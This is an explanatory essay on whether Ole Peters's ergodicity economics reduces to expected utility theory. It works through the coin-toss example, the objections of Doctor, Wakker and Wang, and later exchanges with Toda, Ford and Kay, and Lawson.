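# Does ergodicity economics reduce to expected utility? The objection of Doctor, Wakker and Wang

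## What is the ergodicity problem that Peters finds in economics?

Expected utility theory is the standard economic account of choice under risk, which covers decisions whose results depend partly on chance, such as whether to insure a house or how much of one's savings to put into shares. An agent who follows the theory assigns each possible outcome a number called its utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute, believes that this way of averaging involves an overlooked mistake. The average covers everything that might happen, but a person lives through only one sequence of events, and the results of that sequence can be very different from the average.

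Peters's alternative is ergodicity economics, a research programme that models people facing risk as maximizing the long-run growth rate of their wealth. He began working on it around 2006, according to the Santa Fe Institute, and published a textbook with Alexander Adamou in June 2025. The best-known statement of his case, "The ergodicity problem in economics", appeared in Nature Physics in 2019. Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in the same journal a year later with "Economists' views on the ergodicity problem", which argues that expected utility theory does not make the kind of assumption Peters attributes to it.

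### The coin toss

Peters's standard example is a repeated bet on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the gambler's current wealth and tails removes 40%, so winnings and losses compound over the rounds. Suppose the gambler starts with $100.

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. After one round, it is ½ × $150 + ½ × $60 = $105, a gain of 5%. Each further round multiplies expected wealth by 1.05, so after 100 rounds it is about 131 times the stake, or about $13,150. Peters also calls this figure the ensemble average, meaning the average wealth at one moment across an enormous crowd of gamblers, each with a separate coin.

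A single gambler who starts with $100 has $150 after heads, then $90 after tails. The other order also gives $90. In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters stresses that a head followed by a tail for one person differs from a head for one person and a tail for another. By the law of large numbers, the share of heads settles at one half over a long run, so a typical pair of rounds multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The factor per round is the square root of 0.9, about 0.949, so the gambler loses roughly 5% a round, and with probability one the fortune shrinks towards nothing. After 100 rounds the median gambler, with 50 heads and 50 tails, has about 0.005 times the stake, or 52 cents.

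Both calculations are correct. Two rounds are enough to see how they fit together. The four equally likely histories end at $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their mean is $110.25, exactly what two gains of 5% would give, and yet three of the four lose money. Over 100 rounds the gap becomes grotesque. A gambler needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, which has a probability of about 14%. More than half of the $13,150 comes from histories with 71 heads or more, and only about one gambler in 62,000 has such luck. (Exactly 71 heads would turn the $100 into roughly $117 million.)

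### Bernoulli's answer

The coin toss is a bargain if judged by expected value alone, which was the first quantitative rule for choice under risk. Pascal and Fermat invented the expected value in 1654, and Christiaan Huygens soon afterwards reasoned that a choice between two closed hands, one holding three shillings and the other seven, is worth five shillings. In 1713 Nicolas Bernoulli described a problem with this rule, now called the St Petersburg paradox. Somebody tosses a coin until it first shows heads and pays the player $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Every possible length of the game adds 50 cents to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, but hardly anyone would pay much to play.

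Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, English translation 1954), responded by averaging the utility of the money instead of the money itself. He imagined a very poor man who comes by a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. He concluded that the worth of a gamble must depend on the utility of the money, which depends on "the particular circumstances of the person making the estimate". He then supposed that a small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to what the person already owns, so du = b dx/x, where x is wealth, u is utility and b is a constant. Integrating gives a logarithmic utility function. With u(x) = ln x, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, whether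 from $100 to $200 or from $1 million to $2 million.

Bernoulli also gave a method that avoids logarithms. For n equally likely outcomes, it takes the nth root of the product of the possible final fortunes. For Peters's coin, this gives √(150 × 60), or about $94.87, so one toss is as bad as a certain loss of $5.13. Dividing $94.87 by the original $100 gives the same 0.949 found by following one gambler through time.

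The modern theory keeps Bernoulli's structure and drops his insistence on one particular curve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility. Philosophers mostly use this as a rule for how people ought to choose, while economists have often used it to describe or predict how people do choose. Decision theorists today usually take utility to measure preference, including preference among gambles, and not an amount of pleasure.

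Whether an agent takes the coin toss then depends on the utility function. With linear utility, u(x) = x, the agent maximises expected wealth and accepts. With log utility, an agent who owns $100 compares ½ ln 150 + ½ ln 60 ≈ 4.552 with ln 100 ≈ 4.605, and declines. The shortfall, about 0.053, is the same at every level of wealth, so this agent declines however rich he is. Even with the square-root utility that Gabriel Cramer suggested in 1728, the agent narrowly declines, because his expected utility is 9.997 if he accepts and 10 if he doesn't. The economist Roger Farmer makes the point about log utility against Peters in *The Peters Paradox*. Peters disputes the reason economists give for using the logarithm, not the arithmetic.

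### Which quantities are ergodic

The time average of a quantity is its average along one history as that history grows long. Here, a quantity is called ergodic if its time average equals its expected value. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, require that the expected value stay constant over time and that the average along a single history converge to it with probability one. The idea comes from nineteenth-century physics. When a quantity is ergodic, a physicist can replace its average over the long history of one system with a much simpler average over the system's possible states.

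Wealth in the coin toss fails the test because its expected value grows forever. Wealth also fails in much less extreme games, so Peters looks for another quantity that passes. Which quantity passes depends on the wealth dynamics, the rule by which wealth changes over time. Dynamics are additive if gains and losses are fixed sums of money, and multiplicative if they are proportions of wealth.

Peters and Gell-Mann also consider an additive version of the same coin toss, in which a gambler who starts with $100 wins $50 or loses $40 each round, regardless of his current wealth. He can presumably borrow if he runs out of money. His expected wealth rises by $5 a round, reaching $600 after 100 rounds, so wealth is again not ergodic, but the change in wealth is. Each round's change takes one of the same two values with the same probabilities, independently of earlier rounds, so his average gain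 per round settles at the expected value of $5.

Under multiplicative dynamics the change in dollars no longer behaves like this. At $100 a toss means plus $50 or minus $40; at $10,000 it means plus $5,000 or minus $4,000. The logarithm repairs the trouble because it turns multiplication into addition. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the factors by which successive rounds multiply wealth, then after T rounds

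ln W(T) = ln W(0) + ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_T.

For the coin, each term is either ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 or ln 0.6 ≈ −0.511, whatever the gambler's wealth, so the law of large numbers applies. The average change in log wealth along one history converges to ½ × 0.405 − ½ × 0.511 ≈ −0.053 a round, which corresponds to multiplying wealth by about 0.949 each round. This average exactly equals the change in expected utility that made the log-utility agent decline.

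### The growth criterion

Peters's growth criterion is to choose the option with the highest time-average growth rate of wealth. How that growth rate is defined depends on the dynamics of wealth, and Peters and Adamou (2026), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, explain why by starting with growth that involves no chance. If wealth grows linearly, x = gt, its growth rate g is the rate of change of x. If wealth grows exponentially, x = exp(gt), the rate of change of x keeps increasing, and the constant g is instead the rate of change of ln x. When chance is involved, no function of wealth changes at a perfectly constant rate, and the closest substitute is a function whose rate of change is ergodic. Peters and Adamou call this function the ergodicity transformation. It is wealth itself for additive dynamics and log wealth for multiplicative dynamics.

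Declining the bet gives a growth rate of zero. Under the criterion, a gambler should therefore accept the additive coin, which has a growth rate of plus $5 a round, and reject the multiplicative coin, which has a growth rate of minus 0.053. For a gambler with $100, the first toss is identical in both games: $150 or $60, with even chances. The verdicts differ only because repeated tosses affect wealth differently in the two games. A log-utility agent who considers one toss at a time declines both coins at $100, and keeps declining the additive coin until he has more than $200.

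This relies heavily on repetition, and Peters and Gell-Mann accept that, as a consequence, a list of outcomes and probabilities is not a well-defined problem until someone specifies the process the gamble belongs to. They regard the textbook "one-shot" gamble as ill-conceived, because any gamble affects what a person can do next. For example, someone who has lost a house cannot bet it again. They make an exception for a bet after which the player dies immediately, and they do not offer their methods for such cases.

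Peters and Gell-Mann also hold that people don't choose the dynamics of their wealth. Additive dynamics would give a millionaire and a pauper the same chance of gaining $10,000, which is plausible for small bets on dice but not for much else. Multiplicative dynamics give them the same chance of gaining 1%, which Peters and Gell-Mann think is usually closer to the truth, though Peters and Adamou allow that a worker with wages and no savings may be nearer the additive case. Under multiplicative dynamics, fluctuations themselves slow the growth of wealth over time. A sure gain of 5% a round eventually makes a person rich, while a repeated coin toss with the same expected gain can make them poor, so a person can have reason to avoid risk without any special preference for safety.

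Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge that the two formulas are old. They name the expected change in wealth after Huygens and the expected change in log wealth after Laplace, who revised Bernoulli's treatment of the ticket price in the 1810s. They claim their contribution is the reason for using either one.

### The charge against economics

Peters argued in 2019 that expected utility theory and its descendants "make an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". He attributes this to the order in which the ideas developed. Mathematicians built the basic tools for thinking about risk in the seventeenth century, and physicists first asked when an expected value matches a time average some 200 years later. By then, using the expected value was standard. Bernoulli had questioned whether money was the right quantity to average, but he still used an expected value.

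On this account, an expected value is useful in two situations. One is a large group whose members actually pool their winnings and losses, although Peters and Gell-Mann note that under multiplicative dynamics the group size needed grows exponentially with time. The other is when the quantity is ergodic. Otherwise, Peters sees no reason why a single person should care about the expected value. Peters and Hulme, in *Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility*, a post from May 2025, describe it as an average over parallel universes. Their title comes from applying the coin toss to an agent with linear utility. This agent accepts every round because expected utility rises by 5% each time, but the agent's actual utility tends to zero with probability one.

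Peters also objects to how economists explain people's choices. Bernoulli's successors read the curve of a utility function as a fact about a person's attitude to risk. Peters thinks that much of what they attribute to temperament is due to circumstances. On his account, if someone's wealth grows multiplicatively, choosing as though they had log utility is how they end up with more money, so the logarithm describes how their wealth grows rather than their psychology. Peters and Gell-Mann complain that the psychological reading is circular, since an economist encodes a person's choices in a utility function and then derives the same choices from it. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* extends the complaint to behavioural economists, who have treated departures from older standards of optimality as signs of irrationality. Turning down the coin toss, for example, looks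 irrational when judged by expected wealth, even though it is sensible for someone who wants their wealth to grow.

Peters and Adamou concede that an expected-utility agent whose utility function is the ergodicity transformation will make the same choices as someone who follows the growth criterion. They maintain that only their approach derives the function in advance, from the dynamics, and that this makes it testable. If the same person moves from an additive game to a multiplicative one, the utility function that an economist would infer from the person's choices should change from a straight line towards a logarithm.

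## What did Doctor, Wakker and Wang object, and how has Peters answered?

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), by Doctor, Wakker and Wang, filled one page of Nature Physics, and Peters's *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020) filled the next. The critics set out their full case in a much longer supplement, and Peters has developed his answers in later papers with colleagues. Doctor is a health economist at the University of Southern California. Wakker and Wang work at the Erasmus School of Economics in Rotterdam, which announced the critics' paper as a defence of economics against "naïve and haughty views in physics".

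### Does anyone have to receive the average?

In 2019 Peters wrote that he does not "harvest the average psychological consequences of the actions of my multiverse clones". Doctor and colleagues think he misreads expected utility theory as saying that the agent receives the expected utility, which nobody does. A log-utility agent with $100 values Peters's coin toss the same as a certain $94.87, but the toss will leave him with either $150 or $60. The agent does have to imagine an outcome that will not happen, as does anyone who buys fire insurance.

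To explain why the agent should care about an average that he never gets, Doctor and colleagues point to the classic justifications of expected utility by Frank Ramsey, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and by Leonard Savage, none of which involves clones or averages over time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from a person's preferences among gambles. If those preferences meet a few conditions (for instance, someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), utilities can be assigned to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

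The utilities come from a person's choices. If $60 has a utility of 0 and $150 a utility of 1, and a person finds $100 for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of $150 and a 40% chance of $60, then $100 has a utility of 0.6. For this one person facing one choice, Peters's coin has an expected utility of 0.5, the chance of getting $150. That is less than 0.6, so the person declines.

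Doctor and colleagues call expected utility a static theory for this reason, but it can still be applied to a sequence of bets. Ford, an economics researcher at Oxford, points out that a finite multiplicative process can be recast as a one-off choice. For example, someone deciding whether to commit to two rounds of the coin toss compares keeping $100 with a 25% chance of $225, a 50% chance of $90 and a 25% chance of $36.

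The answer for two rounds may differ from the answer for one. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, objects that the growth criterion seems unable to distinguish a single toss from a commitment to two, because both look the same when repeated forever. Expected utility can distinguish them. Suppose somebody has $100, needs $150 by tonight and cares about nothing else. One toss gives a 50% chance of success and committing to two gives 25%, so one toss is better. If the person needs $200, one toss is useless and committing to two still gives 25%. The growth criterion rejects the coin in every case. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *In this particular battle between physicists and economists, I'm taking the economists' side* (2020), also treats betting once and betting 50 times as different problems. Fifty rounds might bring the gambler sums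 so large that extra money matters much less to him, which is a reason to refuse.

Peters and Adamou still think that the average needs a physical meaning. In their 2026 paper they describe it as an average over "imagined possible worlds" and ask what connects it to the life of the person deciding. They argue that the long-run growth rate is connected to that life, because a single person will realise it with a probability that approaches one as time passes. They also find it remarkable that von Neumann did not explicitly consider the problem when he and Morgenstern wrote about utility in 1944, since he had done important work on ergodic theory in the early 1930s. They offer growth as an alternative foundation that starts from the dynamics of wealth instead of a person's preferences.

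The point about von Neumann could equally support the other side. He was as well placed as anyone to notice a missing ergodicity assumption, and he built expected utility theory without one. The time average also has a problem similar to the one Peters finds in the ensemble average, because nobody plays forever. Peters and Adamou grant that luck determines the result of any finite sequence. For a gambler with ten rounds left, infinitely many rounds are about as hypothetical as infinitely many gamblers, although the time average becomes a better guide as the number of rounds increases.

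Peters and Adamou also write that an expected-utility maximiser is guaranteed to lose actual utility over time unless his utility function is the ergodicity transformation. This claim is too strong. It holds for the linear-utility agent in the coin toss, but the square-root agent declines the bet and loses nothing, and an agent more cautious than the log-utility agent will often get rich more slowly.

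### Who assumes ergodicity?

Peters's central criticism of expected utility theory is that it assumes ergodicity. Doctor and colleagues argue that his own theory makes that assumption and expected utility theory does not. Expected utility theory makes no claims about processes in time, so it cannot assume anything about how averages over time behave, whereas Peters can use an expected value to calculate a long-run growth rate only if the rate of change he has chosen is ergodic.

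Little seems left to dispute here. Peters and Adamou now list the ergodicity of the growth rate as an explicit condition, alongside the existence of a time-average growth rate. They also say classical decision theory represents wealth by a random variable "without dynamics", which is close to what Doctor and colleagues mean by static. Peters and Adamou complain that the founders of utility theory overlooked ergodicity, which is different from saying that they assumed it. Peters can still argue that economists should check for ergodicity before they use an expected value to predict how someone will fare over time, but economists who use it only to rank gambles don't need that check.

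The condition also limits Peters's own theory. Peters and Adamou show that the condition holds if successive changes in transformed wealth are independent and have the same probabilities throughout. For wealth that changes continuously, they derive a test of whether any transformation achieves this. Some ordinary cases fail the test, such as savings that earn a fixed rate of interest but also rise and fall by random amounts unrelated to wealth.

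In the supplement, Doctor and colleagues write that Peters's theory and expected utility have similar mathematical properties, and that growth rates may predict people's preferences wrongly. They do not claim there that his theory is just expected utility under another name. The claim that ergodicity economics is a small special case of dynamic choice theory, the study of decisions made in sequence, comes from the economist Ben Golub, who recommended the critique in a Twitter thread. Altmetric, which tracks online discussion of research, also lists a message about "our recent paper", presumably by Doctor, Wakker or Wang. Its writer agrees with many of Golub's reasons and describes Peters's theory as faithful to "only a narrow subset of preferences".

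### A choice over three rounds

The critics' most concrete objection is an example in which the growth criterion appears to lead to a bad choice. A person has $10,000 and must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A multiplies wealth by 10^−3 every round. Process B multiplies wealth each round by 10 with probability 0.9999, and by 10^−200,000 otherwise.

After three rounds, A leaves a thousandth of a cent. B leaves $10 million with a probability of 0.9999³, or about 99.97%, and otherwise practically nothing. Virtually everyone would choose B, as Doctor and colleagues say. But wealth grows multiplicatively in both processes, so the growth criterion compares the average change in the logarithm of wealth. In base 10, this is −3 a round for A. For B it is

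0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × (−200,000) ≈ −19.

The criterion therefore selects A. It would also reject B if the alternative were to keep the $10,000.

Doctor and colleagues also explain how to construct more examples. For any m, one can replace the probability 10^−4 with 10^−m and then make the loss severe enough to reverse the ranking. If the loss factor is 10^−n, n has to exceed roughly 4 × 10^m. The disaster can therefore be as unlikely as one wants, for any starting wealth and any finite number of rounds.

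The example also counts against log utility. Over the three rounds, the expected base-10 logarithm of final wealth is −5 for A and about −53 for B, so a log-utility agent also picks A. The logarithm has no lower limit, so it differs enormously between a thousandth of a cent and 10^−200,000 dollars, even though neither amount can buy anything. With square-root utility, B has the higher expected utility, about 3,161 compared with 0.003 for A. An economist can therefore respond to the example by denying that people have log utility when they are close to ruin. This response is harder for Peters, because he derives the logarithm from the multiplicative dynamics and not from a personal preference that he could adjust.

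His defence would have to come from the long run. Peters and Adamou say that an individual should choose a process if, after a long enough time, it will almost certainly have produced more wealth than the alternative. Formally, let Δx and Δx* be the changes in wealth under the chosen process and the alternative. For every ε between 0 and 1, there must be a length of time after which

P(Δx > Δx*) > 1 − ε.

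A does meet this condition against B, because B's disaster must happen eventually and a single disaster puts A ahead for tens of thousands of rounds. But the probability that A is ahead is 0.03% after three rounds and about 10% after 1,000. It reaches one half only after about 6,900 rounds, or 6,900 years if a round lasts a year. By then A has reduced the $10,000 to about 10^−20,800 dollars. If A is ahead, B has left about 10^−193,000 dollars, and the person is ruined either way. If B is ahead, it has turned the $10,000 into more than 10^6,900 dollars.

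After 100 rounds of the coin toss, by contrast, there is about an 86% chance that someone who declined the coin is ahead of someone who played. The good and bad results both come up often, so a fairly short history shows what the game is like. B's bad result comes up once in 10,000 rounds on average, so three rounds show almost nothing about it.

A reply could draw on Peters and Adamou, who say that an expected value has a valid interpretation in terms of time when the quantity is ergodic and the observation time is long compared with the mixing time, which is roughly how long a process needs to show its typical behaviour. Three rounds of B are far too few, so on this reading the growth criterion doesn't apply and therefore doesn't recommend A. That is a reasonable answer to the example, but it is a serious limitation for a theory of choice under risk, because many decisions that people find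 hard involve a rare disaster and a limited number of years. Such decisions are a much wider class than the bets before immediate death that Peters and Gell-Mann set aside.

Ford and Kay (2023) made a related criticism of ergodicity economics in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), a group of eleven that includes Peters and Adamou, published a reply alongside it. According to Hulme and colleagues, Ford and Kay believe that the theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. Hulme's group agrees that this would justify a critical stance, but answers that uncertainty is large in the regime where its model operates. In a rejoinder, Ford and Kay maintained that their criticism remained unanswered.

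The two sides may mean different things by uncertainty, as the coin toss illustrates. The standard deviation of log wealth, a measure of its spread, is about 0.46 after one round, 4.6 after 100 and 46 after 10,000, so uncertainty about wealth keeps growing. The growth rate is the change in log wealth divided by the number of rounds, and its standard deviation falls from 0.46 to 0.046 and then to 0.0046. Hulme and colleagues are right that a gambler's wealth can remain very uncertain. But one option is almost certain to be ahead only when uncertainty about the growth rate is small, and in a short game it may not be.

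A more basic question is why anyone should maximise growth. Rao notes that Peters supported this goal in 2019 by saying what he himself would optimise. A professional gambler may well share the goal, but people at a friendly poker game often don't. Rao would accept that if people want to maximise growth, they can use Peters's method to do so. Doctor and colleagues also point out that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, which is a problem for growth maximisation as a description of behaviour.

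### Spending along the way

A growth rate depends only on where wealth starts and finishes and how long it takes, so it ignores how people live in between. Doctor and colleagues consider this a more fundamental problem than the three-round example. People want to avoid large temporary drops in income and to spend more while they are raising children. Suppose two people's wealth rises from $10,000 to $1 million over 40 years. Both have a growth rate of about 12% a year, even if one of them spent a decade unable to pay the rent. Taken literally, the growth criterion would also imply that people should spend nothing they could invest at a profit, because money they spend stops growing.

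Economists study these trade-offs in life-cycle theory, which deals with how people should spread their spending over a lifetime, and in the theory of economic growth. Doctor and colleagues say that both fields use more refined criteria than growth rates, and that some outcomes have no growth rate because they are not quantities. Gelman makes the underlying point that money has no utility in itself, only through what people buy with it.

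Peters and Adamou set the matter aside by leaving out what they call the hedonic question of how much pleasure people get from money, and considering a utility function that depends on wealth alone. Their evolutionary argument for maximising growth is that agents who do so will accumulate more resources than others in the long run and come to dominate their environment. This might explain why growth-maximisers become common, but it gives little reason for a parent with school fees to become one. They also mention work in ergodicity economics on discounting, the lower value people place on later payments, but a theory of when people want to receive money still needs an account of when they want to spend it.

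Rao traces the difficulty to how Peters chooses the utility function. If the dynamics of wealth completely determine the function, nothing about the agent can affect it. Two people with the same investments would then have to treat a risk the same way, even if one has a mortgage and could be out of work for a year.

### Is time the main explanation?

Doctor and colleagues also reject Peters's hope that attention to time will remove much of the psychology from economics. They accept that time is everywhere, but so are risk, other people and molecules. A neuroscientist could argue just as well that economists should always study neuroscience, because all decisions come from brains. Many questions in economics, such as how to design an auction or divide goods fairly, don't centre on risk or time. Economists already study growth where it is central, as in finance, usually without assuming ergodicity,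 and they treat volatility as central there too.

Doctor and colleagues also cite thousands of studies that found differences between individuals, including one with 2,939 subjects from 30 countries. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people in 30 countries also live in very different circumstances, which Peters would expect to make their choices differ. Researchers in Copenhagen ran a better test by moving the same people between additive and multiplicative games. Peters relies on this experiment, but Doctor and colleagues dispute its design and analysis.

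Peters and Adamou now state their view more moderately. They borrow the economist Herbert Simon's comparison of behaviour to a pair of scissors, in which one blade is the agent's thinking and the other is the environment, and say that ergodicity economics emphasises the environment. This leaves more room for psychology than Peters did in 2019. Rao argues that Peters's theory always contained some psychology, since it assumes that people judge probabilities correctly, can work out long-run averages and care about growth.

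Neither side defends expected utility as an accurate description of what people do. Doctor and colleagues point out that economists have known for decades that people systematically violate it, most famously in the Allais paradox, and that many now prefer generalisations such as prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built from psychological findings. Peters and Adamou are unimpressed by the generalisations too, and quote a review by Daniel Friedman and colleagues, who found that such theories can closely fit a particular set of choices after the fact but predict new ones poorly. Doctor and colleagues think the remedy is more psychology, while Peters and Adamou would first look at how a person's wealth changes over time.

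## Is the growth criterion a special case of expected utility?

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Peters and Adamou work out when expected utility theory and the growth criterion must lead to the same choices. They start from the requirement that the chosen process will almost certainly be ahead after a long enough time.

If v is any function that increases with wealth and two processes start from the same wealth, the one that is ahead in wealth is also ahead in v, so they can be compared by their changes in v. Dividing by the elapsed time Δt gives a rate, r = Δv/Δt. For the growth criterion to match expected utility, this rate must have a time average and be ergodic, and the person's utility function u must be the same as v, apart from the choice of zero and unit. The expected gain in utility per unit of time is then the long-run growth rate, so the same option maximises both.

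### Finding the utility function

For wealth that changes continuously, Peters and Adamou write

dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dW.

Here a(x) is the predictable part of the change over a short time dt, and b(x) sets the size of the random part. The term dW is a random shock with mean zero. They look for a utility function that changes in the same way at every level of wealth, so that du = α dt + β dW with α and β constant. Its average rate of change along one history then converges to α, which is also its expected rate of change.

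Itô's lemma, the version of the chain rule for random processes, gives

du = (a u′ + ½ b² u″) dt + b u′ dW.

The random part is constant only if u′ = β/b. Putting this into the bracket and setting the bracket equal to α gives the condition

a = b(α/β + b′/2).

The size of the fluctuations, b, therefore determines the utility function, and the condition holds only if the predictable part of the dynamics, a, fits that function. If fluctuations have a fixed size, b = σ, utility is linear and a must be constant, as in additive dynamics. If fluctuations are proportional to wealth, b = σx, utility is logarithmic and a must also be proportional to wealth, as in multiplicative dynamics. Fluctuations proportional to √x give Cramer's square-root utility.

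Peters and Adamou can also start from the utility function. If it has a twice-differentiable inverse, they can construct dynamics under which a person with that utility maximises growth. One of their examples is the exponential function u(x) = e^x, which economists would normally take as a sign of liking risk. In the matching dynamics, wealth fluctuates less as it grows, so taking risks is a good way for a poor person to become rich, and one who gets lucky will probably stay rich.

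The mapping is flexible enough that an observer who knows only someone's choices could explain almost any smooth utility function by inventing suitable dynamics. Such an explanation would be as circular as the psychological ones that Peters and Gell-Mann criticise. The mapping yields real predictions only if the observer knows the dynamics independently of those choices.

### Wages and waiting times

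Many people have both a salary and some investments. Suppose someone adds c dollars a year from wages to savings that have an expected return μ and volatility σ:

dx = (c + μx) dt + σx dW.

The fluctuations are proportional to wealth, so the logarithm is the only candidate utility function. The condition then requires c + μx = σx(α/β + σ/2) at every level of wealth x. The right-hand side is a multiple of x, but the left-hand side is one only if c = 0. Since c is not zero for a person who saves part of a wage, no utility function satisfies the condition for that person.

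Wages matter much more to the growth of a small fortune than a large one. The predictable growth of log wealth is c/x + μ − σ²/2, and for someone who saves $3,000 a year, c/x is 30% at a wealth of $10,000 and 0.3% at $1 million. If μ is greater than σ²/2, wages stop affecting the growth rate in the long run. With μ = 5% and σ = 18%, a job that lets someone save $3,000 a year and one that lets them save $30,000 both lead to long-run growth of about 3.4% a year, although the better-paid person is always richer. A log-utility agent who looks ten years ahead would still prefer the better-paid job.

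Uncertainty about when a payment will arrive causes a different problem, because the expected growth rate can differ from the growth rate over repeated plays. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (Berman and Kirstein, 2021) studies gambles that pay a known amount at an unknown time. Suppose a lottery pays $60 after either two weeks or ten, with even chances. Someone who plays it repeatedly receives $60 every six weeks on average, or $10 a week. The expected growth rate is $18 a week, the average of $30 a week for the two-week wait and $6 a week for the ten-week wait.

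No utility function of wealth can make these two rates equal in general, because wealth rises by $60 however long the lottery takes to pay. To bring the expected rate down to $10, the $60 would have to count as 33.3 units of utility, but as 58.3 if the lottery paid after five or seven weeks instead.

Expected utility can still match the growth criterion here if utility depends on the delay. For a fixed payment, the growth criterion picks the shortest expected wait, and an agent who loses one unit of utility for each week of waiting makes the same choice. Berman and Kirstein accordingly state that growth maximisation over time lotteries satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

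If the payments can differ, however, the same rule can violate one of those conditions, independence, which requires that two equally good options remain equally good when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third option. For example, $10 after one week and $100 after ten weeks both give $10 a week, so a growth-maximiser is indifferent between them. Suppose each option now carries a 50% chance that the person instead waits one week and gets nothing. With repetition, the first brings in an average of $10 every two weeks, or $5 a week, and the second $100 every eleven weeks, or about $9 a week. The growth-maximiser now prefers the second, whereas an expected-utility agent who was indifferent before would remain indifferent.

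The evidence on time lotteries doesn't clearly favour either the growth criterion or the standard theory of discounted utility. Berman and Kirstein reanalyse an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues in which 196 people chose between payments with the same expected delay. The growth criterion implies indifference, and discounted utility implies a preference for the less certain date. Across ten choices, the share who preferred the more certain date ranged from 37% to 73%. This share tended to be higher when the expected growth rate exceeded the time average by more, which neither theory predicts.

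### One utility function or several

The growth criterion reduces to expected utility if each kind of dynamics can have its own utility function and a matching function exists. It does not if one fixed function of wealth must be used for all dynamics and applied to one gamble at a time. For example, Peters's gambler with $100 accepts an even chance of $150 or $60 in the additive game but refuses it in the multiplicative game, and no function u can make ½u(150) + ½u(60) both larger and smaller than u(100).

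Even then, the growth criterion allows only one function for each kind of dynamics, whereas expected utility allows many. *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) illustrates this with an investor who keeps a constant share of wealth in a risky asset, with expected return μ and volatility σ, and the rest in a safe asset with return r. Wealth grows multiplicatively, and the growth rate is highest when the risky share is (μ − r)/σ².

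Toda's expected-utility investor has the utility function x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures aversion to risk. This investor's best share is (μ − r)/(γσ²), which equals the growth-maximizing share only when γ = 1, the case of log utility.

For example, suppose the safe asset returns 2%, the risky one has an expected return of 7%, and volatility is 20%:

| Investor | Share in the risky asset | Long-run growth per year | Chance of a loss after ten years |
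|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-maximiser, or γ = 1 | 125% | 5.1% | 26% |
| γ = 2 | 62.5% | 4.3% | 14% |
| γ = 5 | 25% | 3.1% | 2% |

The growth-maximiser borrows an amount equal to a quarter of their wealth to buy more of the risky asset. An investor with γ = 5 gives up two percentage points of growth a year but is much less likely to have lost money after ten years. This is a reasonable preference under expected utility theory, but under the growth criterion it must be either a mistake or the result of misunderstanding the market. On Peters and Adamou's mapping, γ = 2 would maximise growth if fluctuations rose with the square of wealth, so that someone twice as rich faced fluctuations four times as large, which is not the case in Toda's market.

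Toda's main complaint is that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions to count as science. This seems too harsh, because in his own example the growth criterion predicts the exact share that an investor will hold, while expected utility predicts it only up to the unknown γ. He makes a stronger point when he asks what ergodicity economics would recommend to someone who lives for three periods, earns an income and has to choose how much to spend and how to invest the rest. He had found no answer by 2023, and Peters and Adamou's current paper doesn't provide one either. Their condition fails even for a constant wage with no spending decisions.

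### Equivalent or incompatible?

Ford and Kay describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. They say they prove that growth-optimal approaches are "necessarily always incompatible with expected utility theory". They also conclude that a general theory of decisions under uncertainty cannot leave out psychology. Toda's growth-maximiser and log-utility investor hold the same portfolio, so Ford and Kay can't mean that the theories never recommend the same choice. Ford has since said that growth-optimal approaches are incompatible with expected utility theory "in general".

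A gamble over which process a person will live with shows the incompatibility. Suppose a career has an even chance of making someone's wealth grow at 6% or 1% a year for life, and the alternative is a certain 3%. Expected utility can rank these options, but the growth criterion can't, because neither option is almost certain to be ahead, however long the person waits. Peters and Adamou's conditions exclude the career because its long-run growth rate depends on which process the person gets.

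In their reply, however, Hulme and colleagues reject a "claim of equivalence by Ford and Kay", although Ford and Kay conclude that the two theories are incompatible in general. The reply's summary of Ford and Kay suggests a source for the confusion. Hulme and colleagues read them as arguing that a theory confined to cases without measurable uncertainty would give only trivial results, identical to a version of expected utility. If each option's growth rate were certain, anyone who wanted more money would choose the highest. Agreement in that special case is consistent with general incompatibility. Hulme and colleagues also point to experiments in which the two theories make different predictions, which would count against equivalence but fits well with Ford and Kay's conclusion. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay say that the eleven authors misinterpreted them.

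Lawson (2022), in *Expected Growth Criterion*, tries to locate the disagreement by writing down axioms for an agent who maximises growth. Four resemble those of expected utility: preferences are consistent, have no sudden jumps, stay the same when both options are mixed with the same third option, and favour more wealth over less. These leave the agent free to have many utility functions. A fifth, the ergodicity axiom, removes that freedom by requiring the agent to rank processes by the long-run growth rate of transformed wealth. The growth criterion departs from expected utility in this axiom, which comes close to assuming the criterion outright.

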